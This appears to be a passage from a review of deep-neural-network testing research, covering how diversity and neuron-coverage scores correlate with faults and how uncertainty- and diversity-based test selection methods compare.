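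The standard-deviation score did worse than geometric diversity. Its correlation with faults was significant in only 10 of the 30 comparisons: three for each Cifar-10 network, two for LeNet-5 on MNIST, one each for LeNet-1 and SVHN, and none for Fashion-MNIST. This count exaggerates the gap between the two scores, because a correlation across 60 sets has to reach about 0.25 to be significant, and the standard-deviation score's correlations often fell just short. They were positive in all 30 comparisons and averaged 0.19. Geometric diversity had the higher correlation in 25 comparisons and the lower one in two, and the scores tied in three.

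### How large is a correlation of 0.3?

The square of a rank correlation is the share of the variation in one set of ranks that a straight-line fit to the other accounts for. For ρ = 0.3 this is 9%, and for the 30 results it ranges from 6% to 15%. Geometric diversity therefore accounts for little of the variation in how many faults random test sets find. All 30 correlations are weak on the common scale that calls anything below 0.4 weak.

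If diversity scores and fault counts both follow bell curves, a rank correlation of 0.3 means that the more diverse of two image sets finds more faults about 60% of the time, leaving out ties, compared with 50% by chance.

The gain in faults is also small. If the clusters are equally large, random sets of 100 images find an average of 12.6 faults in ResNet20, with a standard deviation of about 3.2. With a correlation of 0.3 between diversity and faults, a set whose diversity is one standard deviation above average would find about one more fault than the average set.

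Each correlation is also imprecise because it comes from only 60 sets. An observed value of 0.3 is compatible with a true value from about 0.04 to 0.52. Thirty such correlations together would be much stronger evidence if they were independent.

### Are the 30 results independent?

The 30 results come from six networks and four image collections. The two MNIST networks classify the same test images, as do the two Cifar-10 networks. For each network, the researchers clustered the mispredictions once and used those clusters for all five set sizes, so a misleading clustering would distort all five results in the same way. All the diversity scores and clusters also rely on features from VGG-16, so a bias in those features could affect the whole table.

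Luck is still an unlikely explanation. If there were no real correlation, a single comparison would come out positive and significant only about one time in 40, so even four such independent results, one for each image collection, would be very rare. A more serious alternative is a bias that affects every comparison, which more comparisons of the same kind would not remove.

The results are also more alike than chance would normally allow. Suppose the true correlation is 0.31 everywhere. With 60 sets per comparison, the measured value would typically be off by about 0.12, so 30 independent values should range from about 0.05 to 0.55. The measured values range only from 0.25 to 0.39. Only about 20 of the 30 should have been significant, but all of them were. For the standard-deviation score, with a true correlation of 0.19, the same calculation gives nine significant results, and the researchers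 found ten.

Overlap between the test sets may explain some of this agreement. Two random sets of 1,000 images from a pool of 10,000 share about 100 images, and two networks tested on the same images will make some of the same mistakes. But the four collections have no images in common, so overlap probably does not explain all of it. Researchers who repeat the experiment should expect more scatter and some non-significant results, even if the true correlation is 0.31.

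### Random sets are nearly equally diverse

Randomly sampled image sets have very similar diversity. A random set of 100 images from a collection with ten equally common classes will almost certainly include all ten. Geometric diversity rises with the number of classes in a set, so the fault experiment compares only sets with close to the highest diversity.

Kim and colleagues found something similar when they compared random samples of Cifar-10 test images with the full test set. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between them, which is zero when two distributions are identical, averaged 0.0000587.

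A narrow range weakens a correlation. Suppose the correlation between diversity and faults is r in a collection of test sets that vary widely in diversity, and that we then keep only sets whose diversity scores have a standard deviation u times as large. If the relationship is a straight line with even scatter around it, the correlation among the remaining sets is

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

A correlation of 0.6 drops to 0.29 when u is 0.4. So a correlation of 0.3 among random sets could reflect a much stronger relationship among sets that differ more, but the experiment does not show whether it does.

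Comparing these results with the correlations of 0.26 to 0.82 that Feldt and colleagues found in ordinary programs would therefore be misleading. Those correlations are between diversity and code coverage, not faults, and they come from test sets chosen to differ widely in diversity.

### Why did mispredictions not correlate with diversity?

Aghababaeyan and colleagues began counting clusters after preliminary experiments showed no significant correlation between diversity and the share of mispredictions in a set. They did not publish the figures, but suspected that repeats had hidden the relationship. If so, counting clusters should make a large difference in sets with many repeats and very little in sets with few.

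In a set of 100 images, few mispredictions share a fault. For ResNet20, such a set contains about 14 mispredictions on average, including those that belong to no cluster, and reveals about 12.6 faults. If the clusters are equally large, the two counts have a correlation of about 0.95 across random sets. When two quantities have a correlation of r, a score that is uncorrelated with one of them can have a correlation of at most √(1 − r²) with the other. So a diversity score that is uncorrelated with the number of mispredictions could have a correlation of at most 0.31 with the number of faults, and only if it perfectly predicted the small difference between the two counts.

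In sets of 1,000 images, many mispredictions repeat the same fault. A random set contains about 138 mispredictions but only about 96 faults, and the correlation between the two counts drops to about 0.79. A diversity score uncorrelated with the number of mispredictions could then have a correlation of up to 0.61 with the number of faults. If half of the mispredictions are in a tenth of the clusters, this maximum rises to about 0.41 for sets of 100 images and 0.79 for sets of 1,000.

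If diversity works only by avoiding repeats, its correlation with faults should be much higher in large sets than in small ones. For ResNet20 it was 0.26 with 100 images and 0.28 with 1,000. The average over the six networks was 0.30 at both sizes. If the diversity score were unrelated to mispredictions, it would have to predict the few repeats in sets of 100 images with a correlation of 0.6 to 0.8 to produce ResNet20's 0.26, which seems unlikely.

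A simpler explanation is that the more diverse sets also contained somewhat more mispredictions, but the preliminary experiments didn't detect this. If those experiments also used 60 sets per comparison, a true correlation of 0.2 would fail to reach significance about two-thirds of the time. The nonsignificant correlation with mispredictions and the correlation of 0.3 with clusters may then reflect nearly the same relationship, with one result just below the significance threshold and the other just above it.

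Diverse sets may contain more mispredictions because geometric diversity rises when a set contains unusual images, which a network may be more likely to mispredict. Geometric diversity also rises when images have larger feature values. If unusual images produce the correlation, diversity partly measures difficulty, and a tester who can run the network could look for difficult images directly. The correlation between diversity and mispredictions at each set size would help settle the question.

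### Networks that fail often

The two MNIST networks make many more mistakes than they should. LeNet-5 classified 87.85% of the test digits correctly and LeNet-1 classified 84.5%. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* reports accuracies of 98.68% and 94.86% for networks with the same names on the same dataset.

The mistakes on training images suggest why. LeNet-5 got 8,055 of its 60,000 training digits wrong, or 13%, slightly worse than its 12% on the test digits. A network that does no better on its training images than on new ones has usually not learned them well. The 12-layer Cifar-10 network shows the more usual pattern, getting 2% of its training images and 17% of its test images wrong. The SVHN network got 0.2% of its training images and 12% of its test images wrong.

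Arcuri and Briand complained that studies of adaptive random testing used programs with unreasonably high failure rates. The same complaint applies to the MNIST networks, because a developer whose digit reader got one digit in eight wrong would retrain it before looking for separate faults. The complaint applies less to the experiment as a whole. The Cifar-10 and SVHN networks had learned their training images, and their correlations averaged 0.29 to 0.30, close to the MNIST average of 0.33. The result therefore doesn't depend on poorly trained networks, though all six had high failure rates, between 12% and 17%.

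High failure rates also make the correlation easier to measure. At 98.68% accuracy, random sets of 100 digits contain 1.3 mispredictions on average, and about a quarter contain none. Nearly all the sets reveal zero, one or two faults, which leaves little variation for diversity to explain. A random set would need to be about nine times larger to contain as many mispredictions as the sets that Aghababaeyan and colleagues drew for LeNet-5. In *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, random sets of 50 to 200 digits contained one misprediction on average for the more accurate LeNet-5, and no fault clusters.

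The weak correlation therefore applies to networks that fail on about one input in seven. A tester would need far more labelled images to find out whether it also holds for a network that fails on one in a hundred.

### Has anyone repeated the experiment?

As of late 2026, no independent team appears to have repeated the correlation experiment, whether on other kinds of data, with features from a different network, or on newer networks under test. Several papers rely on the result without testing it. *TopoMap* (2025), which divides test inputs into regions by their features, cites the correlation as support for choosing inputs by their features. It also notes that Aghababaeyan and colleagues studied only images, and it does not use diversity scores because they are specific to one kind of data.

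*Fuzzing the brain* (2025) uses geometric diversity to measure the variety of failures its testing method finds in models that control brain stimulation. It describes earlier work by Aghababaeyan and colleagues as showing that diversity correlates with finding misclassifications, but they reported a correlation with fault clusters and no significant correlation with misclassifications. *Fuzzing the brain* also measures how the unsafe outputs are spread across the electrodes, because input diversity does not capture this.

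Other researchers have tested different scores:

| Work | What it compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Abbasishahkoo and colleagues | Their concept-based score with geometric diversity | No comparison with faults |
| *Towards Reliable AI* (2023) | Existing diversity scores with the number of bugs found in tests of self-driving cars | Zero, weak or inconsistent correlations |
| *Towards Reliable AI* | Its own new scores with the number of bugs | Strong correlation |

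The driving result comes closest to testing the correlation claim outside image classification. It is evidence against a general link between diversity and faults, although its tests are whole driving scenarios, which differ from single images in many ways. The researchers who designed the new scores also reported the strong correlation for them, so that correlation needs an independent test too.

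Vekariya, Golagha and colleagues (2025) propose another score, which measures how widely each class's images are spread in the internal activity of the network under test. They intend it as a substitute for mutation testing that takes less computation, and used it to identify weaknesses in the test sets of three popular benchmarks. Because the score depends on the network under test, it could in principle reflect that network's weaknesses, which a VGG-16 score cannot.

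*Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* is the nearest independent check on geometric diversity. It selected the most diverse sets and counted the faults in them, rather than measuring a correlation across random sets. Averaged over 30 settings, which include text and Android apps as well as images, the diverse sets contained 3.95 fault clusters, compared with 4.01 for random sets, and 21.8 mispredictions, compared with 21.6.

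This is evidence against the selection claim, but only indirectly against the correlation claim, because a correlation among random sets may not hold for the most diverse sets in a pool. However, Aghababaeyan and colleagues recommend geometric diversity for guiding tests because it correlates with faults, and in the first broad attempt by another team to use it this way, it did no better than random choice.

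## Does neuron coverage link diversity to faults as code coverage does?

Testers often value varied tests for programs because varied inputs tend to run more of the code, and a test can reveal a defect only if it runs the faulty line. According to Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, the same reasoning motivates coverage measures for neural networks, although a fault could be in any part of the network. If this reasoning held for networks, it would explain why more diverse image sets tend to reveal more fault clusters.

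Code coverage is no use for testing neural networks because every image goes through the same multiplications and additions, so a single image runs practically all the code. Since 2017, researchers have therefore counted the neurons a test set activates instead of the lines of code it runs.

### Neuron coverage and its variants

Each neuron in a network adds up its weighted inputs and passes on a single number, its activation. In many networks a negative sum becomes zero, so the neuron contributes nothing to later layers. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test.

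Suppose a layer has four neurons, and each neuron's activation ranged from 0 to 1 on the training images. A tester runs two new images:

| Neuron | Image 1 | Image 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| C | 0 | 0.3 |
| D | 0.4 | 1.2 |

At a threshold of 0.5, image 1 activates only A, while image 2 activates A, B and D, so the two images together cover 75% of the neurons. The other common measures give different answers:

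| Measure | What it counts | Coverage here |
|---|---|---|
| k-multisection coverage, k = 4 | Quarters of each neuron's training range that a test hits | 6 of 16, or 37.5% |
| Boundary coverage | Regions above and below each training range that a test hits | 1 of 8, or 12.5% |
| Strong activation coverage | Regions above the training range only | 1 of 4, or 25% |
| Top-k coverage, k = 1 | Neurons that are the most active in their layer for some test | 2 of 4, or 50% |

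Surprise coverage uses a surprise score for each image, which is high when the image's activations are unlike those seen in training. The tester divides the range of scores into sections and calculates the percentage that the tests hit. If the range runs from 0 to 4 in four equal sections, and the two images score 0.7 and 2.5, surprise coverage is 50%.

Neuron coverage depends heavily on the threshold and on the range of the neurons' activations. In the example, it is 100% at a threshold of 0 and 50% at 0.75. Byun and colleagues point out that some networks use neurons whose activation is always above zero, so at a threshold of 0 one image covers nearly everything. Other networks use neurons whose activation runs from −1 to 1, and their coverage is much lower. Two equally accurate networks can therefore get very different scores from the same tests.

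Image 2 alone also reaches 75% neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.5, so adding image 1 does not increase coverage, even if the network gets image 1 wrong.

### Early success with adversarial examples

Pei and colleagues introduced neuron coverage in *DeepXplore* (2017). They altered images, for example by changing the brightness or adding black rectangles, until several networks built for the same task gave different outputs. These differences served as the oracle, so nobody had to label the images. They also favoured changes that activated more neurons. All 10,000 MNIST test images together covered only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three digit-reading networks, which suggested that ordinary testing left much of a network unexplored.

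In 2018 Ma and colleagues proposed the k-multisection, boundary, strong activation and top-k coverage measures. They added adversarial examples to ordinary test sets and found that coverage rose on most of these measures. They took this as a sign that a test set with higher coverage is more likely to reveal mispredictions. Jinhan Kim, Robert Feldt and Shin Yoo proposed surprise coverage in 2019.

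The evidence from adversarial examples was weaker than it looked. An adversarial example is an input that someone deliberately altered to make the network answer wrongly. If adding such images raises coverage, that doesn't show that raising coverage will lead a tester to wrong answers. The altered images are also unfamiliar to the network, which could raise coverage whether or not the network gets them right.

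Li and colleagues made the first of these objections in 2019, arguing that the search for adversarial examples, rather than high coverage, probably accounted for the reported successes. On ordinary test images, they found no strong correlation between coverage and the number of mispredictions. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* reported a similar result in 2020, with a positive correlation when the test sets included adversarial examples but no significant one otherwise. In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Dong and colleagues retrained networks on new inputs that raised coverage and found that this did not make the networks harder to attack.

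### What happens when testers raise coverage on purpose

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested the claim in the direction that matters to a tester. They modified two standard attack methods so that, besides causing errors, the altered images also raised neuron coverage. The modification pushes the activations in a layer towards their average, which lifts quiet neurons over the threshold. They made 2,095 test sets, with more than 200,000 images in all, for eight networks that classify digits, classify small photographs or predict steering angles. They then calculated how coverage correlated with three qualities of a test set:

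| Quality | Strong positive correlations | Negative correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attacks that succeed | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Realism of the images | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Even spread of the network's answers | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

The last row matters for diversity because some classes activate more neurons than others, so raising coverage pushes the network's answers towards those classes. Test sets with higher coverage could therefore have less varied outputs.

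The method may explain part of the first row, because an attack that must also raise coverage has less freedom to cause errors. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making neuron coverage the goal when generating tests, but they do not call it useless.

In ordinary software, developers write tests that cover more code, fix the bugs these tests expose, and end up with a better program. The equivalent for a network is to retrain it on the images it gets wrong. Yan, Tao and colleagues did this with eight networks and three image collections in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (2020). They used test images that reached different levels of coverage and measured how accurate the retrained networks were under attack. Higher coverage did not consistently produce better networks.

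Yan and colleagues also compared tools that search for high coverage with attacks that only search for errors. The coverage tools usually made larger changes to the images, which people could see. They compare using such images to testing a program with inputs it was never meant to accept. Retraining a network on the coverage tools' images protected it against the same kinds of change but not against the standard attacks, and training against a standard attack did not protect it against the coverage tools.

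### Testing both links on ordinary images

Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested each link of the chain on unaltered images. They reused the random image sets from their diversity experiment and calculated seven coverage measures for each set. With six networks and five set sizes, this gave 30 correlations with fault clusters for each measure:

| Measure | Positive and significant, out of 30 |
|---|---|
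| k-multisection coverage | 5 |
| Top-k coverage | 4 |
| Surprise coverage, from likelihood | 3 |
| Neuron coverage | 2 |
| Boundary coverage | 2 |
| Strong activation coverage | 2 |
| Surprise coverage, from distance | 0 |
| Geometric diversity, for comparison | 30 |

Eighteen of the 210 coverage correlations were positive and significant. If coverage and faults were unrelated, chance would produce about five. So there may be a real but very weak relationship: a true correlation of 0.08 in all 210 cases would produce about 20 positive and significant results. On the 12-layer network and the two MNIST networks, the coverage correlations average less than 0.1, compared with about 0.3 for geometric diversity.

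The correlation could also change sign with test-set size. For LeNet-1, the correlation between boundary coverage and faults was −0.30 with sets of 100 images and 0.32 with sets of 200, and both were statistically significant.

The link between diversity and coverage was about as weak. Of 175 correlations between geometric diversity and a coverage measure, 13 were positive and significant, three were negative and significant, and 159 were not significant. About four would be positive and significant by chance.

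These figures nearly rule out coverage as the explanation for diversity's correlation with faults. If diversity revealed faults only by raising coverage, and the relationships were roughly linear, that correlation would be the product of two others: diversity with coverage, and coverage with faults. The product could not exceed the correlation between coverage and faults, which was below 0.1, yet diversity's correlation with faults was about 0.3.

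The coverage result has the same limitations as the diversity experiment, because the random image sets differ little in diversity and the fault clusters use the same features as geometric diversity. However, the shared features can't fully explain the poor result for coverage, because the 2019 and 2020 studies counted mispredictions without clustering them and also found no clear relationship on ordinary images.

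The settings may also matter. Aghababaeyan and colleagues divided each neuron's range into 1,000 sections for k-multisection coverage. One image hits at most one section per neuron, so 100 images can cover at most 10% of the sections. They also left out two newer measures because the software for one failed to run and their results for the other differed from the published ones.

### A neuron is not a line of code

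Yan and colleagues suggest why the analogy with code coverage fails. A line of code either runs or doesn't, and a test that runs a new line exercises a new piece of the program's behaviour. A neuron's activation varies continuously, so at a threshold of 0.5, a neuron that goes from 0.49 to 0.51 becomes covered even though the network's answer may hardly change. Yan and colleagues think a network's behaviour may depend on the pattern of all its activations together rather than on which neurons are active.

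Four neurons, A to D, that are each either on or off have 16 possible activation patterns. One image that activates A and B and another that activates C and D reach 100% neuron coverage with only two of those patterns. If the network fails only when A and C are active together, these two images will not reveal the fault. Researchers can count patterns instead, but the number of possible patterns doubles with each added neuron.

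Tests cannot reveal a defect in a line of code they never run. Networks have no such guarantee, because nearly all of a network's weights may contribute to each answer. An image can therefore produce a new kind of error without activating any new neuron. A tester can also often work out from an unrun line which input would reach it, but an uncovered neuron gives little guidance on what to do next.

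Byun and colleagues respond with a measure that doesn't depend on the network under test or its neurons. They train a separate network to compress each image into a few numbers, split the range of each number into sections, and count how many combinations of sections the tests reach. With two numbers and ten sections each, there are 100 combinations. This count is close to a diversity score. In experiments on nine networks, the measure produced more balanced test sets than neuron-based measures and was almost as good at revealing failures. Every measure's effectiveness varied a lot with the images, the network and the settings.

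### Coverage for language models

Research on coverage has continued despite these results. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) still justifies the approach by analogy with code, where running more statements makes finding problems more likely. In 2023, Yuan and colleagues proposed a newer measure, neural coverage (NLC), which adds up how strongly the neurons in each layer vary together over the test set. Kim and colleagues object that adding tests can lower the NLC score, and that the score can depend on the order of the tests.

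*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested seven measures, including NLC, on language models such as BERT, T5 and Llama-2. The researchers took 5,000 texts that a model handled correctly and made two altered versions of each. One had a small change that left the answer the same, such as "Htow" for "How", and the other had a change that made the answer wrong. This separates the effect of an error from that of an unfamiliar input, which the early studies had not done.

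Adding the texts with wrong answers raised coverage by 0.32% more than adding the harmless ones. For BERT and similar models, boundary coverage rose by 0.198 with the wrong-answer texts and by 0.193 with the harmless ones. Nearly all of the increase that earlier researchers had credited to errors could therefore come from the unfamiliar wording.

Coverage did better as a measure of diversity. Ren and colleagues took a small part of the texts and added slightly altered copies until the set was back to its original size. They also made a larger set this way. A good measure should rank the original texts highest and the smaller set of copies lowest, and the coverage measures did so in 44 of 56 cases. On BERT, boundary coverage was 0.496 for the original texts and 0.323 for copies of a few of them.

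This is consistent with the weak correlations between diversity and coverage on images, because thousands of different texts and a set of near copies differ far more in diversity than two random image sets do. Coverage can detect a large loss of variety, but this experiment didn't test whether the more varied sets revealed more errors.

Some researchers have designed new measures for language models. *LeCov* (2024) accounts for how a neuron's activation changes as a language model writes its answer one piece at a time. One of its measures counts neurons that are highly active at a single step, and another counts those active more than a set number of times during the whole answer. These measures still define coverage by activation, so they need the same test against harmless changes.

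The size of these models is another obstacle. Byun and colleagues calculate that recording which of 100 million units a single test covers takes about 12 megabytes. In a 2026 comparison of selection methods, though, neuron coverage did best on predicting steering angles.

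## Does picking the most diverse inputs beat random or uncertainty-based picking?

Testers cannot work out which inputs to label from a weak correlation between diversity and fault clusters across random sets. To compare selection methods directly, researchers have each method pick the same number of inputs from the same unlabelled pool, then reveal the labels and count the faults among each method's picks. In the broadest comparison so far, the most diverse sets found about as many fault clusters as random sets, while sets chosen by scores that predict wrong answers found several times as many as either.

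### Scores that predict wrong answers

Feng and colleagues proposed the best-known uncertainty score, DeepGini, in 2020. If a network gives an input the probabilities p₁, …, pₘ for its m classes, the score is

1 − (p₁² + … + pₘ²).

An image scores about 0.02 if the network gives one digit a probability of 0.99, and 0.69 if it gives one digit 0.40, another 0.38 and splits the rest equally among the other digits. Two simpler scores are one minus the highest probability and the gap between the two highest probabilities, where a smaller gap means more uncertainty. The tester runs the network once on every input and labels those with the most uncertain outputs.

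A network can also be confident and wrong. Testers can look for such cases with surprise scores, which compare an input's internal activations with those of the training data. In the distance-based version, a is the distance from the input to the nearest training input of the predicted class, and b is the distance from that training input to the nearest one of any other class. The score is a/b. Suppose the network classifies an image as a 7, the nearest training 7 is 3 away, and that 7 is 2 away from the nearest training image of another digit. The score is 1.5. A typical 7 might be only 0.5 from its nearest training 7 and, if b is still 2, score 0.25. Calculating this score requires the training data and access to the network's activations.

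Some newer methods use other information to pick inputs. *MetaSel* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues, 2025) is designed for networks that engineers have adapted to a new setting by training them further on a few new examples. It trains a second model to predict the adapted network's errors from the outputs of both the adapted and original networks, because the adapted network is more likely to be wrong on inputs where the two disagree. On 68 adapted networks, it found more mispredictions than ten other methods when each picked the same number of inputs.

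### Fifteen methods on the same pools

In *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, Zhang and colleagues compared 15 selection methods in 30 settings, each pairing a network with a pool of inputs. The inputs are handwritten digits, film reviews, Android apps to check for malware, or road images from which to predict a steering angle. Thirteen settings use ordinary test data. In the other 17, the researchers changed the pool, for example by mixing in blurred images, adversarial examples or newer apps. They chose 50, 100, 150 and 200 inputs with each method and averaged the results. They ran methods that involve chance three times.

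Over all 30 settings, the diverse and random sets nearly tied at about four fault clusters each. DeepGini averaged 6.93 and distance-based surprise 10.16, but these scores need class probabilities, so their averages leave out the eight steering settings. Splitting the published results by task allows a fair comparison:

| Method | Mispredictions, 22 classification settings | Clusters | Mispredictions, 8 steering settings | Clusters |
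|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 15.6 | 2.7 | 38.3 | 7.5 |
| Geometric diversity | 15.8 | 2.7 | 38.3 | 7.3 |
| Neuron coverage | 8.6 | 2.2 | 66.1 | 11.9 |
| DeepGini | 59.1 | 6.9 | n/a | n/a |
| Distance-based surprise | 105.1 | 10.2 | n/a | n/a |

In classification, picking diverse inputs did no better than random picking, and DeepGini found about two and a half times as many clusters as either. The surprise score found the most mispredictions in 21 of the 22 settings. The ranking of the methods changed little across budgets and kinds of altered data.

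Neuron coverage did worse than random choice in classification but did best on steering. A steering prediction counted as wrong if its angle was off by more than a threshold, and the researchers averaged the number of wrong predictions over 11 thresholds from 0 to 25 degrees. Most of the road images show nearly straight driving, so sharp turns may activate unusual neurons and also be harder to predict, which would explain why coverage worked on steering.

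Some of the cluster counts are doubtful. For one malware detector, several methods have more clusters than mispredictions, which is impossible. Two film-review settings have identical cluster counts for all 15 methods. Without these three settings, the averages are 2.5 for random choice, 2.6 for diversity, 7.6 for DeepGini and 10.7 for surprise, so the conclusion does not change.

The paper says only that the diversity method selects the test suite with "maximum diversity" and gives the procedure in its published code. No procedure can check every possible set, and a weak search may return sets that hardly differ from random ones. That could explain why the diverse sets contained almost exactly as many mispredictions as the random sets. A stronger search would reach more unusual inputs, but this experiment doesn't show whether those would reveal more faults.

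### Budget times failure rate

Choosing for diversity has little to offer on an accurate network because the chosen inputs contain so few errors. The most accurate digit network in the comparison, a LeNet-5, gets 132 of its 10,000 test images wrong, so 125 images picked without regard to difficulty contain 1.65 errors on average (125 × 0.0132). Even if each error had a different cause, the tester would find only 1.65 faults on average.

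The expected number of distinct faults can never exceed

n × q,

where n is the budget and q is the share of the chosen inputs that fail. Spreading tests apart reduces the overlap between them, but it does not make any single test more likely to fail, as in the case of two tests on an ordinary program. Uncertainty and surprise scores raise q instead:

| Method, LeNet-5 on digits | Mispredictions among 125 | Share that fail | Clusters |
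|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 1.0 | 0.8% | 0 |
| Geometric diversity | 2.75 | 2.2% | 0.25 |
| DeepGini | 51.25 | 41% | 8.25 |
| Distance-based surprise | 59.75 | 48% | 11.75 |

The surprise score found nearly half of the network's 132 errors with 125 labels. A tester who picked images without regard to difficulty would need to label at least 625 to match DeepGini's 8.25 clusters, even if every error found belonged to a different cluster.

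Choosing inputs that reveal different faults becomes important once many of the chosen inputs fail. If only 2 fail, avoiding repeats can reveal at most one more fault, but if 100 fail, a method that ignores repeats may choose mostly inputs that reveal the same kind of mistake.

### When the highest scores repeat the same fault

One such case is a simple linear model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative with 87.5% accuracy:

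| Method | Mispredictions among 125 | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 21.25 | 4.0 |
| Geometric diversity | 21.0 | 4.5 |
| DeepGini | 68.5 | 2.0 |
| Distance-based surprise | 123.0 | 2.0 |
| Distribution-aware selection | 34.5 | 7.5 |

The model mispredicted nearly every review with a high surprise score, but these errors formed only two clusters. The last method, a hybrid, separates inputs that resemble the training data from those that don't, then chooses uncertain inputs from the first group and random ones from the second. It found far fewer mispredictions than selecting by surprise score did, but nearly four times as many clusters.

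The same thing happened on a pool of digits in which half were adversarial examples. The network misclassified all 125 images that the surprise score selected, but these errors formed 6.75 clusters, fewer than the 11.25 formed by the 61 errors in the random sets. DeepGini had the most clusters of the three, with 16.5.

These cluster counts need care, because Zhang and colleagues seem to have grouped each chosen set's mispredictions separately. DeepGini ranks the inputs once, so its top 500 include its top 200. If the researchers had grouped all of a network's errors once and counted how many of those clusters appeared in each set, DeepGini's count could never fall as the budget grew. But for one film-review network, its average fell from 3.0 clusters with 50 to 200 reviews to 2.33 with 500 to 1,000.

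This way of counting faults puts diverse sets at a disadvantage because the clustering algorithm treats isolated points as noise. Ten mispredictions with ten different causes could count as no faults. This hardly matters for the accurate LeNet-5, because a diverse set with 2.75 mispredictions can't contain more than 2.75 faults. It could matter a great deal for the film reviews, where the 21 mispredictions in a diverse set might have anywhere from a few causes to 21. The comparison with DeepGini's 68 is therefore less clear than it looks in the table.

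### Searching for diversity and uncertainty together

If uncertain inputs often fail and diverse inputs repeat each other less, a tester might want both. *DeepGD* describes a method that searches for sets of inputs with high scores on both measures. It uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate sets and improves them by recombining and altering them:

1. Draw 700 random sets, each as large as the budget.
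2. Score each set by its average DeepGini score and its geometric diversity.
3. Take pairs of sets, sort each set's inputs from most to least uncertain, and cut both lists at a random position. Join the two front parts into one new set and the two back parts into another. Replace any duplicates with random inputs.
4. In most of the new sets, find the 2% of inputs with the lowest uncertainty, and replace the half of these that add least to diversity with random inputs.
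5. Score the new sets and keep the best, meaning those that few or no other sets beat on both measures.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for 300 rounds.
7. Among the sets that no other beats on both measures, choose the one closest to an ideal point that combines the highest uncertainty and the highest diversity found.

The researchers tested DeepGD on the six networks from the correlation study. They measured the fault detection rate, which is the number of fault clusters found divided by the largest number that the budget allows. That largest number is the budget or the network's total number of clusters, whichever is smaller. The averages over the six networks are:

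| Images labelled | Random choice | DeepGini | One minus the highest probability | DeepGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12% | 42% | 44% | 47% |
| 300 | 21% | 54% | 56% | 58% |
| 500 | 31% | 68% | 70% | 72% |

Most of the gain over random choice comes from uncertainty. Adding diversity raises the rate by two to three percentage points over the better uncertainty score, or about three more faults with 100 images. DeepGD matched or beat every other method on every network and budget, but its advantage is small enough to depend on details that favour it, since it selects images with the same VGG-16 features that the researchers used to count faults.

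The search method matters as much as including diversity. For 100 images of clothes, DeepGD found 39.6% of the faults, while a version with an ordinary rule for combining sets found 31%. DeepGini alone, which needs no search, found 39%. The researchers compared these versions on two of the networks also used for the main results, so the final design may suit those networks especially well.

Distance-based surprise found 30% of the faults in the *DeepGD* study with 100 images, well below DeepGini, but it clearly beat DeepGini in the later comparison. The networks may explain part of the difference, because *DeepGD* deliberately trained some of its networks slightly badly to leave room for improvement. A tester can rely on both scores beating random choice, but not on surprise beating uncertainty.

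### Cheaper combinations

Geometric diversity is slow to calculate for thousands of candidate sets. In *SETS A Simple yet Effective DNN Test Selection Approach*, Wang and colleagues reduce the number of calculations by discarding the less uncertain inputs first. For a budget of 100, their method keeps the 300 most uncertain inputs and divides them into 100 groups. It then picks one input from each group, using a score that combines uncertainty with the diversity the input would add. This takes about 300 diversity calculations, compared with about 25,000 if the method chose the best of all the remaining inputs at each step.

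Abbasishahkoo and colleagues speed up the diversity score itself. They use their concept-based score, calculated as the entropy of a set's phrases, with ten phrases per image. Their selection method works as follows:

1. Rank all the images by the gap between the network's two highest probabilities, with the smallest gap first.
2. Take images from the top of the list until they fill a tenth of the budget.
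3. Go down the rest of the list, and keep an image only if it raises the entropy of the set.
4. Stop when the budget is full.

Abbasishahkoo and colleagues did not count faults in this experiment. They trained each network further on the chosen images and measured how much its accuracy improved, as a percentage of the improvement from labelling every candidate. Averaged over the budgets they report, the results were:

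| Method | Cifar-10 | Cifar-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty only | 55% | 29% | 16% |
| Concept diversity only | 36% | 24% | 15% |
| Both | 79% | 52% | 38% |
| DeepGD | 57% | 33% | 22% |
| SETS | 47% | 39% | 28% |

For "concept diversity only", the researchers put the images in random order and kept those that raised the entropy. This did worse than uncertainty alone on all three collections, though only slightly worse on ImageNet. Combining the two did much better than either alone. DeepGD was at a disadvantage on ImageNet, where the researchers cut its search from 300 rounds to 10 to make the experiment feasible.

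Researchers ran most of these tests on methods they had designed themselves, and such results often shrink when others repeat them. Gao and colleagues, for example, designed Adaptive Test Selection to choose inputs with varied output probabilities. Aghababaeyan and colleagues report that it found more mispredictions than DeepGini in its designers' experiments, but in the *DeepGD* study it found almost the same share of faults as DeepGini, 42% with 100 images and 54% with 300. *MetaSel* cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which DeepGini consistently did better. As of late 2026, no independent team appears to have repeated the results for concept-based diversity, and the designers of a competing method ran the only outside test of SETS covered here.

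*CAFD*, a second 2026 method from the same group as concept-based diversity, estimates how strongly each phrase is linked to the network's failures. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues report that adding this estimate to the uncertainty score and the distance to training examples significantly improved fault detection. In the formula, the phrases then raise q, whereas concept-based diversity uses them to avoid repeats.

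### Estimating accuracy and choosing data for retraining

*Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a replication study on language models for code, distinguishes finding failures early from estimating a model's overall accuracy with few labels. A test set with a disproportionate number of wrong answers makes the accuracy estimate too low. For example, if a tester labels the 125 most surprising digits and finds that the network got 60 wrong, the estimated accuracy is 52%, even if the network is really 98.7% accurate.

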